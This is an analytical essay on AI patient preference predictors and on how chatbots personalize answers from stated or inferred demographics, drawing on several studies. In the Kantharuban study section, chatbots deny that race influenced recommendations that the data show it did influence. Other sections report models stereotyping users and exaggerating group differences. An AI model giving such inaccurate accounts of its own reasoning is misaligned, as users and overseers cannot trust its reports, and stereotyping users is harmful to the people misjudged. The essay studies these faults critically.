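An experiment shows that people can recognise their own values in an AI system's answers. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 participants to train an AI agent to represent them in planning future care, and found 86.7% agreement with the agent. This figure is hard to compare with the 68% for surrogates because the sample was tiny and people who have just trained an agent may be inclined to accept its answers.

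### The autonomy objection

Some philosophers object to the original predictor even if it is accurate. In its strongest form, which Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper attributes to Stephen John, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To respect a patient who can no longer decide, others must decide on the basis of reasons that she had or would have accepted.
2. The preferences of other people of her age, sex and education are not such reasons.
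3. A group-based predictor decides on the basis of those preferences.
4. Following it therefore fails to respect her, even if she receives the treatment she would have chosen.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so defenders of the predictor have to reject at least one of them. One reply is that the argument confuses reasons with evidence. Suppose a retired nurse comes from a region where people often refuse ventilators. She would never give her region as a reason for refusing one, and a doctor who uses the predictor doesn't have to treat it as a reason for withholding one. Her region is evidence that she would refuse, and her own reason might be what she saw on the wards. The doctor's reason for withholding the ventilator would be that she would have refused it, and she would probably accept that reason.

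Defenders also reject the first premise. They argue that respecting someone's former autonomy means helping her life go the way she wanted. A ventilator affects her life, but the surrogate's reasoning is not part of it. On this view, someone who cares mainly about getting the right treatment should want her surrogate to use any evidence that improves the guess.

But some people also care how others decide for them. The nurse might have left her region in anger and told her family never to judge her by it. If including her region would raise the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 75%, her family must weigh her likely treatment preference against her wish about how the decision is made. Defenders answer that ignoring her wish about the process would be disrespectful but would not violate her autonomy. This distinction doesn't seem to hold, because a wish about who may decide for her, and how,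 is also a wish about her own life.

The problem is smaller if the patient agreed in advance to let doctors use the predictor, because she has then accepted group statistics as a basis for the decision, and the second premise is false in her case. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites earlier research in which patients strongly supported the idea of using a predictor. The objection still applies to people who would have refused, and using the predictor for everyone by default would include some of them.

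The third premise depends on how doctors use the prediction. If they follow it whatever the family says, they are basing the decision on the group's preferences. If the family hears the prediction and can reply that the patient is an exception, it is one piece of evidence among several. But for patients with no family or friends to speak for them, group data may be the only evidence.

### The right to be treated as an individual

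The objection resembles the claim, made in debates about discrimination, that people have a right to be treated as individuals. An employer who rejects a young man because young men often change jobs seems to wrong him even if the statistic is correct. But the right can't forbid all use of information about groups. A doctor who interprets a blood test relies on what happened to other people with the same result. A daughter who says her father would want treatment because he was devout relies on a belief about devout people.

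A more plausible version of the right requires decision-makers to look for evidence about the person and give it proper weight. In the dinner example, the host who thought the guest's compatriots were nearly all alike comes close to violating this right by giving the guest's own orders so little weight. Decision-makers could violate it in the same way if they let a predictor's output outweigh a patient's clear statement to her husband.

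The right may also require others to recognise that a person could have chosen differently from her group. A probabilistic prediction is compatible with this, because a 90% chance that she would refuse treatment leaves a 10% chance that she would accept. Surrogates fail to recognise that possibility if they treat the 90% as certainty.

Courts have a similar problem with *naked statistical evidence*. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying. Many people would think it unfair to fine one spectator on this evidence alone, even though he is 99% likely to have climbed over. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin applied this worry to patient preference predictors.

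A court can leave the spectator alone unless it has strong enough evidence, but S's doctors have no such neutral option, because either continuing or stopping the tube feeding could go against her wishes. This difference weakens the comparison, though less so for CPR, which doctors usually attempt unless they have a clear reason not to. The Swiss prototype predicts preferences about CPR, so using it to withhold CPR would require stronger evidence than using a similar tool to choose between options with no default.

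A personalised language model would avoid much of the objection by using the patient's own words. Starke and Jox argue that it still couldn't respect her autonomy without understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that a prediction can be useful without such understanding, and that the model could point to relevant evidence. In their example, it cites an old email in which a man told a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. A surrogate could check that the email exists, but would find it harder to check whether it led the model to its prediction.

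### When a person's own words mislead

The email is evidence about this man in particular, but he may have written it mainly to comfort his friend. Social media posts raise the same doubt, because people often choose what to post to make a good impression. Earp and colleagues point out that formal planning has this problem too. Someone filling in an advance directive with a doctor or relative may emphasise family and faith and say less about wanting independence.

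A carefully considered answer can also rest on a false belief. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, surveyed older adults in Switzerland and found that those who overestimated survival after CPR were more likely to want it. The overestimates may cause the preference, or people who want to live may be more hopeful about treatment. In the first case, a model could predict a patient's survey answer correctly and still recommend a treatment she would refuse if she knew the odds.

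Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that a predictor should find the treatment that best fits a patient's values, which may differ from the choice she would make. They wouldn't want doctors to withhold intravenous drugs from a patient just because a morbid fear of needles had made her refuse them. But the model would then have to distinguish values from fears and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from any amount of observed behaviour without assumptions about how people decide. Comparing predictions with patients' stated choices would also be an imperfect test, because a model that correctly discounted the fear of needles would appear to be wrong.

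### How changing preferences limit accuracy

People also change their minds about treatment. The psychiatrist Scott Kim (2014) puts the stability of treatment preferences at 60% to 80%. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean that six to eight in ten people give the same answer when asked again, so even a perfect record of patients' earlier answers would correctly predict only that share of their later ones.

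A predictor could be more accurate than a patient's own earlier answer if people have a steady leaning but sometimes answer against it. If everyone answers according to their leaning with probability p, two of a person's answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². When 70% of answers match, p is 0.82, so predicting every patient's leaning would be right 82% of the time. But if some people always give the same answer and the rest answer at random, predicting from their leanings is no more accurate than using the earlier answer.

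| People who give the same answer twice | Highest possible accuracy if everyone wavers equally | Highest possible accuracy if some never waver and the rest answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |

The Swiss prototype's 70.6% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. Asking the same participants about CPR again a few weeks later would help to show which. Finer data can't improve predictions of an answer that varies at random. This may limit the gains from the "race for Px" that *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes, a competition to build ever more personalised predictors in the hope of making them more accurate.

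Newer data can reveal lasting changes of mind. Earp and colleagues argue that a personalised model could include information from a patient's last few weeks, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. That would help only if the recent information is relevant to treatment. It also would not settle whether a preference formed during a frightening illness should count for more than one the patient held for decades.

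### When nobody can check the answer

Grundy could learn from John Greene that he was uninterested in religious themes, but a wrong prediction about an incapacitated patient may never be discovered, because the patient may die or never regain the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues add that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before, since the illness may have changed her.

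*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, a press article, describes a project using patient data from Harborview. The researcher, Ahmad, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. But survivors don't represent all patients. Someone who recovered after treatment may be glad to be alive and say that she would always have wanted it, while patients who died after unwanted treatment can't be asked. The test could therefore make a model that recommends too much treatment look accurate.

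Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors mainly on people who can still decide, as researchers have done with surrogates. Where possible, they would also compare predictions with the answers of people close to losing that ability. These tests measure how accurately a predictor matches answers to hypothetical questions, and using them requires assuming that real decisions are similar.

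Critics and defenders disagree about how accurate a predictor needs to be. According to the 2024 proposal, being somewhat more accurate than surrogates would be enough. Ballantyne and Style objected that this ignores the cost of protecting data, training clinicians and building each patient's model. Biller-Andorno and her co-authors argued that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates if doctors use it to question surrogates or settle disputes among them. In the 2026 review, Earp and colleagues concede that their case is strongest if the model is much more accurate than surrogates, but argue that an equally accurate model would still help patients who have no surrogate. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the review, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

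In the interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but they wanted to decide how to use its prediction. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A prediction could relieve a daughter who feels solely responsible for her father's death, or make her doubt a decision she had felt sure about.

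Ballantyne and Style suggest using the personalised model before the person loses capacity, to draft an advance directive that she can correct. This would avoid much of the problem of checking the predictions, because she could say which were wrong, and her corrections would be better evidence than her old emails. But she might approve a plausible draft without thinking about it, and the approach would help only people willing to read a document about their own incapacity. Decades of campaigns for advance directives have persuaded too few people to do that.

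## Chatbots that are told, or guess, who the user is

Unlike an incapacitated patient, a chatbot's user can object to a wrong guess about what they want, but only if they notice it. A company can attach a profile with the user's age, job or country to every request, and a model can also pick up such facts from what the user writes. Researchers call it *implicit personalization* when a chatbot guesses a user's identity from cues and tailors its answers to that identity without being asked.

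### Answering a survey on someone's behalf

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a profile affects a model's guesses about one person. They used 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values, and 55 of its questions, such as how important friends are and whether competition is good or harmful. Seven language models answered these questions under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the respondent and answered from its "general perspective". In the second, it was given a profile with the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it was given a conversation about careers or investments between the respondent and a chatbot.

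The first main score, *agreement*, is the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all respondents. The second, the *homogenization rate*, is the share of respondents whose own answers were further from their group's typical answers than the model's were. The table also shows how far apart the groups were in the models' answers, as a multiple of the distance between them in people's own answers.

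| Model | Agreement, no information | Agreement, profile | Agreement, career / investment dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue | Distance between groups, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 1.40 |
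| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.52 |

Profiles raised agreement in five of the seven models, but GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029. Most of the agreement comes from what people's answers have in common, because a model with no information about the user gives everyone the same answers and can still score well. The best score without information was 0.599 and the best with a profile was 0.617, so a good population prior did nearly as well as any group prior.

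Llama-3.1-70B gained much more, but the label may not account for all of the gain. The instructions also changed, from asking for the model's general perspective to asking for answers that reflected the user's situation. Giving each model a stranger's profile would have separated the two effects.

### What the 50% baseline means

For 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers when given a profile were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. Zhong and colleagues compare this with a human baseline of 50% and conclude that the models replace individuals with group prototypes. They calculated the baseline by comparing each respondent with other members of the same group. Two randomly chosen members of a group are equally likely to be the one closer to its typical answers, so the baseline had to be about 50%.

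Best estimates vary less than people do, so a forecaster who knows only a person's group label should give everyone in the group an answer near its centre. This forecaster's homogenization rate would be near 100%, and adding random variation to lower it to 50% would make the answers less accurate. By this standard, GPT-5.1 gave answers away from the centre too often.

Even a forecaster who knew a lot about each person would place most people closer to the group's average than their real answers are. Suppose that people's answers to the 55 questions are independent and normally distributed around the group's averages. A forecaster who could explain half of the variation within the group would still do this for more than 99% of its members, and one who could explain 90% would do it for about 89%. Real answers are correlated, which would lower these percentages, but they would stay above 50%.

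A low rate isn't reliable evidence that a model tailors its answers to the individual, either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate in the table and also the lowest agreement with a profile. Zhong and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with random noise, and randomly wrong answers will be far from both the group's centre and the person.

The researchers also shuffled the respondents' group labels 10,000 times. In five models, the homogenization rate for each of the six characteristics was higher with the real labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the models used the profiles, but the models had been instructed to do so.

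The distances between groups are better evidence of a fault. A forecaster with accurate group averages would score about 1 on this measure. Four of the models scored between 1.40 and 1.77, so they exaggerated the differences between groups, as earlier models did with Democrats and Republicans. GPT-5.1 did not, although its homogenization rate was among the highest. Qwen2.5-7B exaggerated the differences by 40%, and its agreement fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it received a profile. Zhong and colleagues point out that this model homogenized most respondents without any gain in accuracy. The most likely reason is that the profile led it to use the wrong group averages.

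### Invented conversations about real people

It would be more serious if a model kept relying on the label when it had evidence about the person. Most of the models don't seem to do this in the dialogues, where GPT-5.1's homogenization rate, for example, fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a conversation contains details about an individual that override the stereotype.

But GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the same profile, without seeing the respondent's survey answers. In one, a 57-year-old Serbian clerk asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The clerk is a real respondent, but he never asked this question, so we can't learn anything about his values from it that isn't in his profile.

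The agreement scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 and three other models scored lower with either kind of dialogue than with no information. Their answers had moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate also fell from 85.1% after one turn of a career dialogue to 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. By the fifth turn, the invented user had typed only 172 words on average, about 80 more than after three, and those 80 words seem too few to reveal so much individuality.

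Zhong and colleagues then used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset also used to test personalised reward models. Three of the four models gave answers significantly further from the group's centre when given these conversations than when given profiles. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented users, but the researchers measured only distance from the group, not agreement with the person, so the answers may not have moved closer to the person's own views.

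In another test, the researchers did give GPT-5.1 evidence about the individual. They added statements from the person's own survey answers to the profile, for example that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They read this as a warning that a chatbot's memory of a user could strengthen stereotyping, though they call the result preliminary. The rise could equally reflect an improvement, because accurate statements about a person might have corrected some of the model's errors, and a forecaster who makes fewer errors usually has a higher rate. The agreement scores would show which explanation is right.

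To test the more serious criticism directly, researchers could give a model ten of someone's real answers and measure how far its predictions for the other 45 move towards that person's own. The hierarchical models in the coupon and Moral Machine studies would provide a standard for how far the predictions should move.

### Two hours of someone's own words

Interviews offer evidence about individuals. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their original answers. The model matched about 69%, which is 85% of the participants' own rate. When it had only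 demographic labels such as age, race, gender and political ideology, it reached 71% of that rate.

Most of the accuracy therefore came from the labels combined with what the model knew about Americans in general. The interviews closed about half of the remaining gap. They also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups, which makes sense if labels describe some groups worse than others. Some of the improvement may come from people stating their opinions in the interviews. For example, someone who describes their church for ten minutes has nearly answered the survey's questions about religion.

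Few users will sit through a two-hour interview, but their conversations contain scattered evidence of their preferences. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use this evidence. They had GPT-5 invent 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences and write conversations that revealed most of these indirectly. For example, a user might ask for help wording an email that mentions what they like to eat. At the end, the user asks a new question, and the model being tested chooses among four reasonable answers, only one of which suits that user.

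Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The GPT-5 variants were right 40% to 55% of the time, a range that includes results from a version of the test in which they wrote their own answers (the paper's abstract gives 37% to 48% for frontier models). Across all the models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fitted the stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that ran against the stereotype.

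These models had evidence about the individual and still did worse when that evidence contradicted the label. This comes much closer to supporting the serious charge than the invented dialogues do. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely on population priors instead of individual behaviour. But some reliance on a prior is correct. If someone with an unusual preference is three times as likely to produce a given conversation as someone with the usual one, but the usual preference is four times as common among similar people, the usual one is still the better guess. The benchmark gives each user preferences of all three kinds, so unexpected preferences may be more common in it than in real life. Its stereotypes also come from GPT-5, which judged whether each preference fitted the persona, and nobody checked how common the preferences are among real people.

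Another of the errors was to attribute someone else's preference to the user, which no prior can justify. When a preference in the conversation belonged to someone else, accuracy dropped to 17.5%, with a margin of error of 11.7 points. A user who asks for a translation of a friend's message about camping has not said that they like camping. Concluding that they do is the same mistake as assuming that a parent likes the mayonnaise their teenager eats.

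Removing the irrelevant parts of the conversations did not significantly improve accuracy, so length was not the main problem. Training helped more. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a running summary of each user in plain language, and it scored 55.2% on the four-option questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. The users in its training data were invented in the same way as those in the test, so its advantage could be smaller with real users. Users can also read and correct the summary, as Grundy's users could have done if Rich had shown them their profiles.

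### Hobbies, holidays and slang

Many users never state their age, race or gender, but a model may infer these anyway. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, generated 120,000 requests for advice on which American university to attend or which neighbourhood to live in. Some users stated their race, while others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or by writing in a dialect. The researchers looked up the racial make-up of the places that seven chatbots recommended.

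The hints consistently moved the recommendations towards places with more people of the hinted race, though less than a direct statement did. Dialect had little effect. The hints came from the models' own lists of things they associated with each race, so they were probably stronger than the hints in an ordinary conversation.

Not every such shift is clearly a stereotype. A volunteer at a Black community organisation might like to live near it, whatever their own race. A good adviser would then use the volunteering as evidence, because it is a choice the user made. Inferring the preference through race is less reliable, because the chatbot must first guess the user's race from the volunteering and then their taste in neighbourhoods from their race, and either guess could be wrong.

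Stating one's race did not guarantee good personalisation either. Llama 3.1 70B kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black, but only 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago lived in them. Users who said they were White got much the same recommendations as users who revealed nothing. A user who leaves out every cue therefore gets the model's default recommendations, which suit some people better than others.

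Asking a chatbot whether a user's race had influenced its recommendations was not a reliable way to find out. Kantharuban and colleagues asked this after each request. The chatbots almost always said yes when users had stated that they belonged to a group other than White, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request only hinted at the user's race. Their denials were often wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro said that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were still 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% for users who had revealed nothing. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and it may not describe how the chatbot produced that answer.

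### When a hobby outweighs a statement

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) examined the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They built 14,000 conversations in which a user introduced themselves and then mentioned six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, all six fitted the stereotype of one group. To see what three small models had inferred about the user, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity.

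In Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of the time after neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. The models almost never revealed this inference when asked, "What is my race?" But when a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

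One reason for such confidence could be that the model counts the same evidence several times. Suppose that 6% of users are Asian and that each item is four times as common among Asian users as among others. One item raises the probability that the user is Asian to 20%. Six items raise it to 99.6% if they are independent, but they usually aren't, because anyone who loves Japanese food is likely to mention miso soup, green tea and sushi. Grundy made the same mistake when it treated two stereotypes based on the same few words as separate evidence.

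The clearest fault appeared when users had already stated their identity. Asking about clothing design is no reason to doubt a man who has said he is a man, yet the probe assigned the wrong gender to Llama's users up to 38.6% of the time when their interests were stereotypical of another gender. Gemma was worse, as the probe favoured the group that users' interests suggested over the one they had named for non-binary users, white users and people with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The wrong gender also appeared in 7.8% to 26.3% more of Gemma's replies to questions that touched on the user's identity.

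These conversations are a severe test, since few people mention six stereotypical interests in a row. The probe also increasingly misclassified Llama's and Gemma's users as children in neutral conversations, though nothing in the text suggested this. The changes in the models' answers are therefore stronger evidence than the probe's classifications.

A user's opinions can also serve as cues. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes that matched either Republican or Democratic voters. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The Republican persona's answers mentioned the economy and local matters more often, and the Democratic persona's mentioned democracy and global matters more often. With three personas and one model, the study is too small to measure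 how large the effect is. It does show that ChatGPT can carry a guess about a user into later conversations, because it had stored the views in its memory. A user who keeps getting one party's arguments may have few chances to show that they disagree, much as John Greene had little chance to show an interest in romance.

### Removing the signal from inside the model

Telling a chatbot to ignore demographics is not a reliable remedy. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the influence of a cue directly. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, or the slang phrase "no cap". Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

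A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Yan and colleagues subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the one with cues. The larger the difference, the more the film recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues that the user was Black changed the recommendations of all five models in the study, as did cues that the user was a child. Cues that the user was White didn't change any model's recommendations. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age, their combined effect was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

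Averaging the differences over many conversations gives a direction, v, that represents one kind of cue. The researchers then reduced that direction in the model's activations, h, as it wrote its answer:

new h = h − α × (v · h) × v

The term v · h measures how much of the direction is present, and with α = 1 the formula removes exactly that amount. Yan and colleagues tried values of α up to 5. At 5, the formula replaces the original signal with one four times as strong in the opposite direction. Their largest effects therefore come partly from pushing the model away from the stereotype, not just from removing the cue.

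In Mistral-7B, reducing the gender direction lowered the share of films with a gender stereotype by 16.9 percentage points and hardly affected the share with a racial one. But in Qwen3-8B, reducing the race direction also reduced the influence of age. Reducing a direction made the targeted kind of film significantly rarer in only seven of 18 combinations of model and cue. An instruction to ignore demographics usually had a smaller effect, and in Mistral-7B it sometimes increased the stereotyped recommendations. Reducing a direction did little damage to general ability, lowering scores on a standard test of knowledge by at most 2.8 points.

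Neplenbroek and colleagues had steered a model back to the identity a user had stated with a similar technique. But when the user had stated no identity, steering the model towards "no information" often made its answers mention the stereotyped group even more.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a guess about identity from an ordinary response to the topic. Someone who has been talking about Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model has inferred their race, or because it is staying on the topic. Removing the signal would prevent a stereotype if the model was inferring race, but would ignore a real interest if it was following the topic. They also note that a child who asks for films should get films for children, so an intervention that removes age altogether could do harm.

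### Which guesses people accept

The studies described so far leave out the people whom the inferences are about. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. The researchers built a tool that produced inferences about each participant's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it rated as especially sensitive. One participant had only eleven, so there were 215 in total.

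Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. They reported more interest than distress, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for inferences that they found intrusive but expected.

Some of the errors resemble those in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had made a single request, which the tool treated as a habit. This participant wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." In terms of the shrinkage formula, the tool had given one observation far too much weight.

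Participants did not find every accurate inference acceptable. Of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate, they did not think 23 were useful for the system to know. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt that an inference linking legal records to gender identity was a violation, particularly in the current political climate. Better statistics would not help in these cases, because the problem is that the system drew the conclusion at all.

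Participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 if outside services used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the company and accepted a trade, but had not done so with advertisers or outside services.

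The eighteen participants were familiar with AI and willing to let a research tool read their chats, so they were probably more relaxed about inferences than most people. Their accuracy ratings may also be too high, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their own personality. They also saw each inference next to the messages it was based on and could say that it was wrong. With Kantharuban and colleagues' chatbots, they would usually have had no stated inference to correct, because those chatbots rarely acknowledged the influence of race when users had only hinted at it.
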